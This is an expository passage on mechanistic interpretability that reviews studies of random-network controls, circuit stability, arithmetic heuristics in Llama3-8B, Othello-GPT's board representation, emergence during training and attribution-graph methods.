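Another way to check a method is to use it where there should be nothing to find. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures. The researchers had deliberately left out the correction for multiple comparisons to show what happens without it. A scan divides the brain into many small volumes, and testing 10,000 of them separately at the usual 5 per cent level will produce about 500 positive results by chance.

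In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability research has similar false discoveries. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a probe could predict this better than chance. The comparison with the salmon is imperfect, because the salmon's brain held no information about the photographs, whereas even a random network receives the review's text and passes on some information about it. The probe may have found something real about the input, which a careless researcher would mistake for something the network had learned.

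The proposed remedy is to compare the trained network with copies whose weights have been randomised. The researcher applies the same method to each copy, scores the resulting explanation, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (1 + number of random copies)

Méloux and colleagues used 20 copies. If the trained network beats them all, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, just under the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. If one copy does as well, the p-value rises to 2/21, or 0.095.

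They tried the test on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but none could be distinguished from the random copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed. For the geographical location of place names, the final layers of a Pythia model did better than copies with randomised layers. The control ruled out some findings but not others. But all of these experiments used probes, which give only associational evidence.

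Other studies of random networks concern features, patterns of activation that researchers interpret as standing for something, such as a word or a topic. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions with random weights. A language model described each feature, and the researchers measured how well the description identified the text that activated it. In many settings the scores for trained and random models were similar, especially for the larger models.

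The features did differ in later layers, where those in the trained models responded to a wider range of tokens and those in the random models still responded to only one or a few. The standard scores did not capture this difference. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) reports a clearer separation between trained and untrained models with another method, which looks for features in a model's raw dimensions. Across untrained versions of three models, an unsupervised search produced one candidate feature in 600 attempts, and it made no sense. The method and the score therefore seem to strongly affect whether random networks appear to have interpretable features.

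Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied a method closer to circuit analysis in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. They used interchange interventions, which test whether a network follows a given algorithm. They trained a reversible function to recode a layer's activations, swapped part of the recoded activations between prompts, and converted the result back. With a flexible non-linear function, randomly initialised Pythia models matched a simple IOI algorithm on 100 per cent of the swaps, although they could not do the task. The trained function probably produced much of this match.

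With linear functions, the match approached 100 per cent only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly as the model's accuracy did. The result therefore argues strongly against allowing unlimited flexibility when matching networks to algorithms, but less strongly against swapping activations itself. It also doesn't apply directly to the original IOI circuit, because Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of heads without training a function to recode them.

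There is little evidence from random networks about circuits themselves. Méloux and colleagues cite earlier exhaustive searches of toy networks, which found incompatible explanations even when the weights were random, but their own experiments include no circuits. Random networks are also awkward to use as a control. A GPT-2 with random weights can't do the IOI task, so its scores on clean and corrupted prompts should be nearly equal, and the usual faithfulness formula would divide by a difference close to zero.

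An easier control is to compare the circuit with a random one of the same size in the same trained model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, does this for two tasks in six models. All twelve circuits beat their random counterparts, by a factor of 1.2 to 7.2 where the ratio could be calculated. It is therefore unlikely that circuit searches pick components arbitrarily, but the comparison doesn't show that a circuit is complete or that no other circuit would pass the same test.

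### Circuits as estimates

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard treat a circuit as a statistical estimate, like the result of an opinion poll. They asked how much circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B might change with another sample, using three simple tasks: IOI, making verbs agree with their subjects, and completing a year range with a later year.

One study first measured exact patching effects for IOI in GPT-2 small. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. Larger studies seldom compute exact effects, which require separate runs for each edge and prompt, and often use edge attribution patching instead. This method estimates all the effects from gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each activation changes. When the first study used this approximation, the standard deviation was often larger than the average.

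The researchers then repeated the whole search on altered sets of prompts. They measured overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72, their overlap is 72/128, or 0.56. Circuit error is the proportion of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

| Change to the prompts | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
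|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the same set, with repeats | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones. This may be because a resampled set has less variety, since it repeats some prompts and leaves out, on average, more than a third of the originals. The result for new prompts is probably the better guide to what another research team would find, and it is more favourable to circuits. The rows are not strictly comparable, since the paraphrasing test left out verb agreement. The error rates also matter, because many of these circuits reproduced the model's answers poorly to begin with.

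Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, two settings produced IOI circuits with an overlap of 0.071, or one shared edge among 14. But every IOI circuit in that comparison disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so the low overlap is weak evidence about circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour. The year task is a bigger problem for defenders of circuits. Two circuits, with 10 and 28 edges, each disagreed with the model on about a fifth of prompts but shared only three edges.

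Defenders can reply that an unstable estimate may still reflect something real. A drug can have a real average benefit even if patients respond differently, and a larger trial will measure that benefit more precisely. Similarly, if the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts is half its average effect, the standard error over 100 independent prompts is only 5 per cent of that average. Strong edges should therefore stay in the circuit from one sample to the next, while edges near the threshold appear in only some samples.

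Some evidence supports this reply. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), a study of image models, repeated its searches with 8 to 128 examples and found that circuits became steadily more stable as the number grew. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) tested an improved estimator, CEAP, on four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. CEAP's circuits varied less than those from an older gradient method and were about as faithful. *Certified Circuits* (2026) offers guarantees that a circuit will not change under limited changes to the set of examples.

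Some of the variation will remain even with better estimation. The CEAP study found that different prompt templates activate different circuits, so it searched each template separately. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of the same task had average overlaps of only 0.30 to 0.66. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard suggest that circuits might still share a stable core when their edge lists differ, since their overlap measure counts weak and strong edges alike. Makou and colleagues found such a core when they varied how common the words in their prompts were. In Pythia models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared across most word-frequency bands recovered at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance.

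*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) treats a circuit as the product of eight choices, including the form of ablation, the metric, the size threshold and the prompts. Three reasonable options for each would give 6,561 ways to analyse one behaviour. At a fixed size, the circuits were more stable than random ones, with instability scores of 0.27 against 0.42. But they did not appear to be versions of one mechanism, because agreement in how they functioned was barely above chance, at 0.015 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

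That result comes from one model and one task, whereas Makou and colleagues studied five models and replicated their main finding on a second task. The studies also varied different things. Adding prompts can reduce the error from a small sample, but changing the ablation or the metric changes the quantity being estimated, so more prompts won't make the results agree.

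## The case that the mechanism is itself a set of shallow rules

Even if researchers agreed on the circuit for some task, it might consist of many shallow rules, each covering some inputs and supplying part of the answer, with no general procedure. This is a claim about what the model has learned, unlike the doubts about prompts and measuring methods.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that a single faithful circuit can combine the parts of several mechanisms, so a high faithfulness score can't show whether the mechanism is a set of shallow rules. Researchers have to look inside the circuit, and much of this debate rests on two cases where they did so, arithmetic and the board game Othello.

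### Arithmetic in Llama3-8B

Nikankin and colleagues gave Llama3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta, short prompts such as "226 − 68 =". The model treats each number in these prompts as one token, so it had to produce the whole answer in a single step. To find the circuit, they patched in activations from an unrelated sum, such as 21 + 17, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed.

A few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the final position. Probes could recover the right answer at that position only from about halfway through the network, where the circuit consists mainly of MLP blocks. The researchers therefore patched the neurons in these blocks one at a time. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 per cent, were enough to keep faithfulness high.

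They then plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. Most of the patterns fell into a few types:

- **Range:** one of the numbers, or the result, lies in a certain interval.
- **Remainder:** a number or the result leaves a certain remainder when divided by, say, 3 or 7.
- **Digit pattern:** a number or the result has certain digits, such as a 1 in the hundreds place and a 2 in the units place.
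- **Equal numbers:** both numbers in the sum are the same.
- **Several results:** the neuron favours two to four unrelated answers (found only for division).

A program assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated the neuron most strongly overlapped by at least 60 per cent with those the rule covers. It matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule. This is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had chosen the types of rule by looking at the patterns, and the program could try many rules on each neuron (the remainder type alone allows 83 combinations of divisor and remainder).

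The ablations are more convincing. When the researchers removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the prompts covered by that type's rule fell by 29 points on average, from about 95 per cent, and it fell less on other prompts. They also chose which neurons to remove for each prompt, using only the rules that should apply to it. This did far more damage than removing the same number of neurons belonging to other rules.

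Nikankin and colleagues call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics". In Pythia-6.9B, they found it at every stage of training they examined, and removing 25 matching neurons per layer always brought accuracy close to zero. They saw no late switch to a general method like the one in the modular addition network.

### How partial rules reach an exact answer

The subtraction 226 − 68 = 158 shows how such rules can work together. The first rule below comes from a real neuron in Llama3-8B. The other two are invented examples of types the researchers found.

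- The answer lies between 150 and 180. A rough estimate of the difference is enough to tell.
- The answer ends in 8. This depends only on the last digits, since 16 − 8 = 8.
- The answer leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3. The two numbers leave remainders 1 and 2, and 1 − 2 = −1, which is equivalent to 2.

Suppose each rule adds one point to the score of every number that fits it.

| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 | Score |
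|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 178 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 188 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 152 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 160 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Only 158 scores 3, because the numbers that fit both of the last two rules are 30 apart (128, 158, 188) and only one of them lies in the range. Together the rules identify the difference, although no single rule computes it.

Without the remainder rule, 158 would tie with 168 and 178. Another rule favouring answers between 150 and 160 would break the tie, so the model can often lose one type of rule and still answer correctly. It can also fail when many rules apply. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 right answers with 50 wrong ones and found that the wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, but that those neurons gave slightly less total support to the correct number.

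### Later findings on arithmetic

That study tested models from 2021 to 2024 on sums done in one step. A newer model that writes out its working may do the same sum differently. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models which split numbers into single-digit tokens might use another method, because the procedures people learn at school depend on handling digits separately.

Later studies give several competing accounts. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds separate circuits for separate digit positions, which is closer to working in columns. It also summarises two rival proposals. In one, a model estimates the size of the answer along one path and finds the exact last digit along another. In the other, the model represents numbers on a helix and adds them using a version of the Clock algorithm.

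These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The first two rules in the example combine a rough size with an exact last digit, and a remainder can be represented as a position on a circle. Nikankin and colleagues accept that circular features play a part, but argue that the model also uses many others.

It is also unclear how far these mechanisms extend beyond bare sums. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a set of attention connections that handled direct arithmetic failed on word problems and code, which suggests rules tied to a format. But it also cites evidence that models convert a word problem into an abstract operation before computing the answer, and that this form stays the same when the wording changes, which suggests something more general.

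### Othello and the board inside the model

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. A legal move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was only the list of squares played, without the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction for the next move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

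Li and colleagues asked whether the model had learned "surface statistics", meaning correlations between moves, or kept track of the board. They first tested whether it had memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, so they trained another model on data that left out every game beginning with a particular one of the four. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate on unfamiliar games was still only 0.02 per cent.

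They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Their best non-linear probe was wrong on 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for probes trained on a network with random weights. To test whether the model used this information, they altered its activations until the probe read a board with one square changed. If the model's predictions depended on this information, they should now match the legal moves on the altered board.

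The researchers counted as errors each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed. The original predictions averaged 2.68 errors when checked against the altered board, and the edit reduced this to 0.12. On boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Correlations between moves can hardly explain the second result, since no game in the training data leads to such a board.

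The edit had to cover several layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) explains that a transformer can build its model of the board over many layers while other layers are already using it, so editing one layer may not be enough to control the result.

The probe scores also need to be compared with a fair baseline. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) built a predictor that used only which player had placed each disc and when, and ignored all changes of colour. It was right on about 80 per cent of squares. A linear probe that classified squares as black, white or empty reached only 74 per cent, so its score was no evidence that the model tracked those changes. But a probe that sorted discs into "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move, reached 99 per cent, against 81 per cent for the simple predictor, so Othello-GPT does represent the changes of colour.

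### Local rules for computing the board

A model can represent the whole Othello board and still compute it with many narrow rules. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 research post by Jennifer Lin and colleagues, describes one neuron that becomes active if the last move was A4 and discs occupy B4 and C4. It then pushes the model towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it is sometimes wrong and later layers have to correct it. It applies only to these squares, not to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. The researchers' best guess was that the model combines many such rules, though they couldn't rule out a compact algorithm working alongside them.

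In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the outputs of their trees, but it did much worse when they used the neurons' average activations instead.

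Singh and colleagues also removed neurons linked to one way of making a move legal, such as trapping discs along a certain diagonal. For squares away from the centre, this cut the move's probability to less than 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of cases where that line made the move legal, but in only 0.8 per cent of cases where a different line did. The effect is specific but far from complete, which they take as a sign that they have missed other mechanisms.

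Their trees take the state of the board as input, so many of the rules in layer 5 work out legal moves from a board that earlier layers have largely computed. Finding these rules therefore doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' result. The model represents the board state, and it uses local rules to compute that representation and to act on it.

Newer experiments test how general the representation is. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained single models on pairs of Othello-like games. When the two games had different rules, a probe trained on one game worked nearly as well for editing the model's representation of the board in the other as that game's own probe. When the games had the same rules but different names for the squares, a single rotation of the activations converted one game's representation into the other's. Such a representation is more abstract than a collection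 of facts about particular move names.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable result in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They further trained Othello models on small new tasks whose answers depended only on the board. A model that relied on the board should then give the same answer whenever two games reach the same position, and usually different answers for different positions. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, against 0.71 for an untrained one, and 0.62 for distinguishing different positions, against 0.84 for the untrained one. The trained models tended to treat different boards alike if those boards allowed the same next moves.

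The two findings are compatible. Li and colleagues tested what Othello-GPT uses to predict moves, while Vafa and colleagues tested what a model carries over to another task after its weights have changed. A model can need a board representation to predict moves and still not start from it when adapting to another task.

Training data also makes a difference. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a model trained on real championship games, of which there are far fewer than 20 million. That model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. The model trained on random games didn't have this fault, but Cao and colleagues found that the total probability it gives to illegal moves rises during the game and reaches 7.1 per cent at move 58.

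### When many rules amount to an algorithm

Any computer program is a set of rules, so finding rules inside a network doesn't show that it lacks an algorithm. The important question is whether the rules form a general method. Researchers can look for signs of one in how the network handles unseen inputs, the length of the shortest accurate description, and the effects of intervention.

Unlike the subtraction method taught at school, which works on numbers of any length, a collection of partial rules works only on the inputs those rules cover. Othello-GPT generalised well when a quarter of all games was missing from its training data. The arithmetic study used numbers only up to 300, and even there Llama3-8B got just 84 per cent of multiplications right. But accuracy alone can't show whether a network uses a general method or a collection of rules, because enough rules will cover any finite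 set of inputs, and a network can carry out a general method imprecisely, as the Pizza networks did when restricted to one circle.

The kind of mistake can be more informative, though it needs careful interpretation. In the example above, losing the remainder rule leaves 168 and 178 as possible wrong answers. A pupil who forgot the first borrow in 226 − 68 would also write 168, so that error fits both explanations. An answer of 178 would point more towards the partial rules.

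Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, argue that a claim of emergence requires a compressed description that still predicts what the system does. They contrast a vast collection of calculators with a mathematician who uses a few ideas to explain more and more. Measured by length of description, the arithmetic mechanism falls somewhere in between. There are 45,451 subtractions with numbers from 0 to 300 and no negative answers. The 3,200 important neurons are a much shorter description than a list of all those answers, but a far longer one than the school method, which takes a few lines.

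Othello-GPT looks no better by this standard. The rule for a legal move on any square fits in one sentence, but the model has different neurons for different squares and directions. In the discussion of the Othello post, one participant argues that a transformer has to check every square in a single pass, so even a general rule would need a separate copy for each square, and many specific rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. If so, a long description partly reflects the architecture and is weaker evidence that the model hasn't learned the general rule.

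The arithmetic rules might also have a shorter description that nobody has written down. Rules about size and remainders resemble the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which McCracken and colleagues used to unite two methods of modular addition. To count as an algorithm, the shorter description would need to predict which rules the model has and where the model will fail. Nikankin and colleagues treated the rules as an unordered collection and did not test for such a description.

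Intervention is probably the best of these tests, because if a network runs an algorithm, changing an intermediate result should change the answer in a predictable way. The Othello network's internal board passes this test well. When researchers changed one square, the network gave the correct legal moves for the new board, even if that board was impossible in real play. In Llama3-8B, removing one type of rule mainly reduced accuracy on the sums that the rule covers, as one would expect if many fairly independent rules contribute to the answers.

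But removing neurons can't show that a model doesn't also have an exact method. A more direct test would look for a place where the model stores the borrow in 226 − 68 and switch it off, to see whether the answer changes from 158 to 168. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses interventions to test rival explanations of how models compare quantities, and its results favour heuristics. The paper cautions that these methods don't rule out exact computation and that one model may use both.

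Some networks also do more than apply rules to the current position. Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that uses a neural network to choose moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that this network represents the best moves later in the game, and that in certain positions its choice of the next move depends on those representations.

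## The case that complex behaviour cannot be read from circuits

Jenner and colleagues found evidence inside Leela Chess Zero that the network uses later moves, which is complex behaviour by most standards. Some critics accept findings of this kind but doubt that researchers can combine them into an account of a large model. They think so many small influences shape a large model's behaviour that a collection of circuits won't explain it, even if every circuit is correct.

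### The argument from complexity

AI Frontiers compares language models to the weather, living organisms and human minds. All are complex systems, with huge numbers of components and countless weak, nonlinear connections between them, so the effects of the parts don't simply add up. For example, a driver often can't explain choosing one parking space over the next, because too many small factors contributed to the choice.

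Circuit searches can miss behaviour that depends on many components with tiny individual effects. Suppose 10,000 components each raise the logit difference by 0.0003. Together they raise it by 3, which is enough to decide the answer, but ablating any one of them makes no noticeable difference. A search like ACDC would discard them all. The researcher would notice the failure, because the remaining circuit would have a very low faithfulness score. High scores for small circuits are therefore evidence that those behaviours aren't spread so thinly, but they don't show whether the same is true of behaviours for which nobody has found a small circuit.

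AI Frontiers also argues that large models are too big for a short explanation to capture fully. A large model's weights fill terabytes, while an explanation a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph long. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, engineers could presumably have built something far smaller. A short explanation must therefore leave things out, and it will tend to leave out the unusual cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, which are often the ones where failures do harm.

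This is a convincing argument against explaining a whole model in a paragraph, but circuit researchers usually explain one behaviour at a time. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer. Adding one sentence about Mary produced attention patterns that the account of indirect object identification (IOI) didn't cover. AI Frontiers gives a similar example from a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly.

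The essay recommends starting with top-down methods such as representation engineering, which the essay's author has worked on. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken those patterns. AI Frontiers points out that models largely keep their overall behaviour when researchers remove entire layers, and concludes that the organisation of the parts matters more than any part alone. This is a fair objection to studying heads in isolation but a weaker one to studying circuits, since a circuit describes how parts are organised.

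Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, take the milder position that researchers should describe a model's behaviour first and then look for mechanisms. They imagine a lab releasing a "Newformer", a model that outperforms transformers but has no attention heads. Tests of behaviour would still apply to it, but much of what researchers know about heads would not help them study it. The discovery of induction heads began when researchers noticed that transformers copy from their prompts. They then looked for heads that do the copying and found induction heads among them.

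They also suggest how to compare descriptions at different levels. The best description B of a model's behaviour is the one that minimises

length of B + α × H(output | B)

where H is the uncertainty that remains about the model's output once B's prediction is known, and α sets how much that uncertainty counts. "GPT-2 small prefers the name that occurs once" is a very short description, and it correctly predicts the preferred name on over 99 per cent of ordinary IOI prompts. A circuit of 26 heads is much longer and can hardly do better on those prompts. By this standard, it is worth having only if it also predicts what happens where the short rule fails, as when both names are repeated.

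### When a behaviour counts as emergent

Krakauer and colleagues say more precisely what a higher-level description has to achieve. To describe a fluid molecule by molecule, one needs the position and momentum of each. Fluid dynamics predicts the flow from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure, and once those are known, the details of the molecules add nothing useful to the prediction. The higher-level description "screens off" the lower level. Krakauer and colleagues want to reserve the word "emergence" for cases where such a description exists, and they say the term typically applies when at least some of five conditions hold:

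- Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation with a simple description.
- Criticality: the system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as water does when it freezes, and its new organisation has a new description.
- Compression: the system forms compressed representations and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
- Novel bases: the system finds a new set of basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it encodes regularities.
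- Generalisation: abilities that arise from one task help with different tasks.

A sudden rise in a test score is neither necessary nor sufficient.

Whether a circuit can be a description of this kind depends on how researchers write it. A list of 68 edges shortens the inventory of parts but introduces no new variables. The algorithm "find the repeated name, rule it out, copy the other" does introduce new variables, and researchers can test whether they screen off the detail beneath them. If they do, replacing one internal state with another that has the same values of those variables should leave the answer unchanged. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test and found that the heads that detect repetition pass on the repeated name's position but very little about which name it is. The Pythia results are also consistent with screening off, since the IOI algorithm persisted while individual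 heads gained and lost their roles.

Krakauer and colleagues point out that the molecules of a gas are alike and follow the same simple laws, which is why averages over them are so informative. Training, by contrast, adjusts each component of a neural network separately, using information from a vast body of text. This difference weakens the comparison with the weather. Organisms and brains are like neural networks in this respect, and Krakauer and colleagues think such systems can still have emergent properties. But to show emergence, they ask for evidence about both the local mechanism and the high-level property, not outward behaviour alone. On this view, circuit research supplies part of the evidence that a complex-systems account needs.

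They consider Othello-GPT's internal board a possible case of emergence through compression. They don't go further, partly because the model may compute the board with a large collection of heuristics, and partly because they find only weak evidence that the board causes the model's predictions. The second reservation seems too strong, because the predictions closely followed Li and colleagues' edits to the board.

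### Abilities that appear abruptly

Abilities that appear suddenly as models get larger are a useful test of the complexity argument. On three-digit addition, one model family scored 1 per cent with 6 billion parameters, 8 per cent with 13 billion and 80 per cent with 175 billion. If a jump like this came from many weak interactions, changing a few components should not reproduce it.

Induction heads were the first well-known case. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) recounts that Olsson and colleagues (2022) found these heads appearing in small language models at the same time as a bump in the training loss and a sudden improvement in the models' ability to learn from the prompt. Xu followed three models with about a billion active parameters and found most of the final induction heads within the first 2 per cent of training. The circuit's membership then kept changing, and the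 heads that qualified when it formed overlapped by only about a third with those in the final circuit. The ability was therefore much more stable than the set of heads.

When two things appear together, that shows only a correlation. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the link by intervening, in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size, each starting from different random weights. For each task they chose one prompt, such as a string of numbers followed by most of the same string, and counted the ability as present if the model's most likely next token was correct. They then searched the saved copies of each model for the first one that passed.

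When a model learned the repetition task depended partly on chance. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but runs of the same size learned it at different times. Some of the smaller models never learned it, while all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. Within a run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between one saved copy of the model and the next. Pass-or-fail scoring can't have created this jump, because probability is a continuous measure.

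Baherwani and colleagues then compared the first copy that passed with the copy just before it, usually 1,000 training steps earlier:

1. They ran the later copy on the prompt and stored each head's attention pattern, the proportions in which it copies from each position.
2. They ran the earlier copy on the same prompt with one head's pattern replaced by the stored one, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. They did this for every head.
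3. They set aside heads whose only change was to attend more to the first token, a common habit that seldom helps to explain a task.
4. They ranked the rest and imposed the patterns of up to 16 heads together.

This recovered most of the gap between the two copies, and larger sets of heads recovered more. The repetition task required both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that copies. Results were broadly similar for completing a repeated word, continuing a numbered list and IOI.

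So an ability can appear abruptly and still depend largely on a change in a few identifiable heads (the largest of these models has 384). This is evidence against treating abruptness itself as a sign of something circuits can't capture. It is less clear how much of the ability the attention patterns explain, because they came from the later copy's own processing of the same prompt. In the IOI example, one head's attention moved from "John" to "Mary" when the ability appeared. Imposing that pattern on the earlier copy directs it to the right name, and finding that name is most of the task. The experiment shows that the earlier copy could use the information once directed to it, but not how the later copy works out where to attend.

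Relying on single prompts is also a problem, because results can differ between prompts for the same task. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same ability appeared at different times in training for different prompts, so they analysed each prompt separately. For a copying task in the 410-million-parameter model, the top 16 heads for two prompts had an average overlap of 0.23, against about 0.05 for heads chosen at random. In one run the overlap was only 0.07. They speculate that a model might learn a procedure all at once but learn gradually when to apply it. All the tasks are elementary, and the researchers leave open whether larger models acquire more sophisticated abilities in the same way.

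Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, avoid the problem of borrowed attention patterns by moving a head's weights instead. They found that Pythia models get worse at IOI before they get better. After 2,000 training steps, the 160-million-parameter model preferred the correct name on only 32 per cent of prompts, well below chance, although it was steadily getting better at predicting text in general. Some heads were already copying the repeated name into the output. The head that would later do most to suppress that name gave under 1 per cent of its attention to the name's second mention, but this rose to 85 per cent within the next 1,000 steps.

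Dahiya and Blondin transplanted this one head's weights from the finished model into the early one, which still computed where the head should attend on each prompt. The early model's logit difference rose from −0.75 to 0.85, and its accuracy rose to 69 per cent. Across models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, the transplant closed between 35 and 68 per cent of the distance to the finished model. The rest of the improvement must come from other changes, but this share came from a single head rather than countless weak interactions. The study also shows a limit of examining only finished models, because the early error came from an imbalance between copying and suppression that had disappeared by the end of training.

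### Preventing a structure from forming

Both studies altered saved copies of a model, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, intervened during training. They studied BERT, which learns by filling in words hidden from a text. Some of BERT's heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. In "The bird builds ugly nests", for example, one head may connect "nests" to its adjective, "ugly", and another may connect it to its verb, "builds".

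These heads formed abruptly, as the model's error dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model began to do much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. To find out whether the heads were responsible, Chen and colleagues added a term to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × attention between grammatically linked words

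With a positive λ, the model pays a penalty for attending to a word's grammatical relatives, so the specialised heads don't develop. With a negative λ, training rewards such attention. These were the average results of three runs after 100,000 steps:

| Grammatical attention | Prediction loss (lower is better) | Accuracy on grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
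| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Preventing the structure therefore reduced grammatical ability, and the sudden improvement on the grammar test did not clearly occur.

Preventing a structure from forming during training gives a different kind of evidence from patching a finished model. By the end of training, the rest of the network has adapted to a component, so removing it may do damage even if it no longer does anything useful. Chen and colleagues compare such a component to the human tailbone, which is left over from an earlier stage. If the structure never forms, the network can adapt to its absence from the beginning, so a lasting deficit is better evidence that the structure matters for acquiring the ability.

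But the penalty experiment doesn't settle what the finished model uses. A network might need a structure during training and not afterwards, and only an intervention on the finished model can test that. The penalty is also fairly blunt, because it discourages every head from attending to words that are often the most informative ones. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the missing information rather than the missing structure. Chen and colleagues' word "necessary" is a little strong for a fall from 0.74 to 0.67 on a test where guessing would score 0.5. They acknowledge that the model eventually develops other ways to represent some of what it needs.

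Encouraging the structure did not improve grammar and made general prediction worse, while briefly suppressing it did no harm. Chen and colleagues infer that grammatical attention competes with some other useful strategy early in training. Even so, Krakauer and colleagues name this finding as a candidate for genuine emergence, because the sudden improvement came with a new internal structure that seems to have a simpler description. Researchers could identify that structure only by looking at individual attention heads.

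### Tracing several steps

All of these abilities are simple, and a defender of the complexity argument could say that none is the kind of behaviour in question. In March 2025, the AI company Anthropic published a method for tracing longer chains of computation in a model that it was selling at the time. The result is an attribution graph, which shows how a model got from one prompt to one output token. Its nodes are mostly features, because single neurons often respond to many unrelated things. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe how to build one:

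1. Train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks with features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output there and at every later layer.
2. Substitute these features for the MLP blocks. This gives a replacement model, which is easier to interpret but inexact. For an 18-layer test model, the best version chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts.
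3. For the prompt under study, add error terms that make up the difference from the original, and hold the attention patterns at their original values. The outputs now match exactly.
4. Calculate each edge as the source feature's activation multiplied by the weight that connects it to the target. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input.
5. Remove nodes and edges that have little influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and loses about 20 per cent of the explained behaviour.

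A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles to get a readable diagram.

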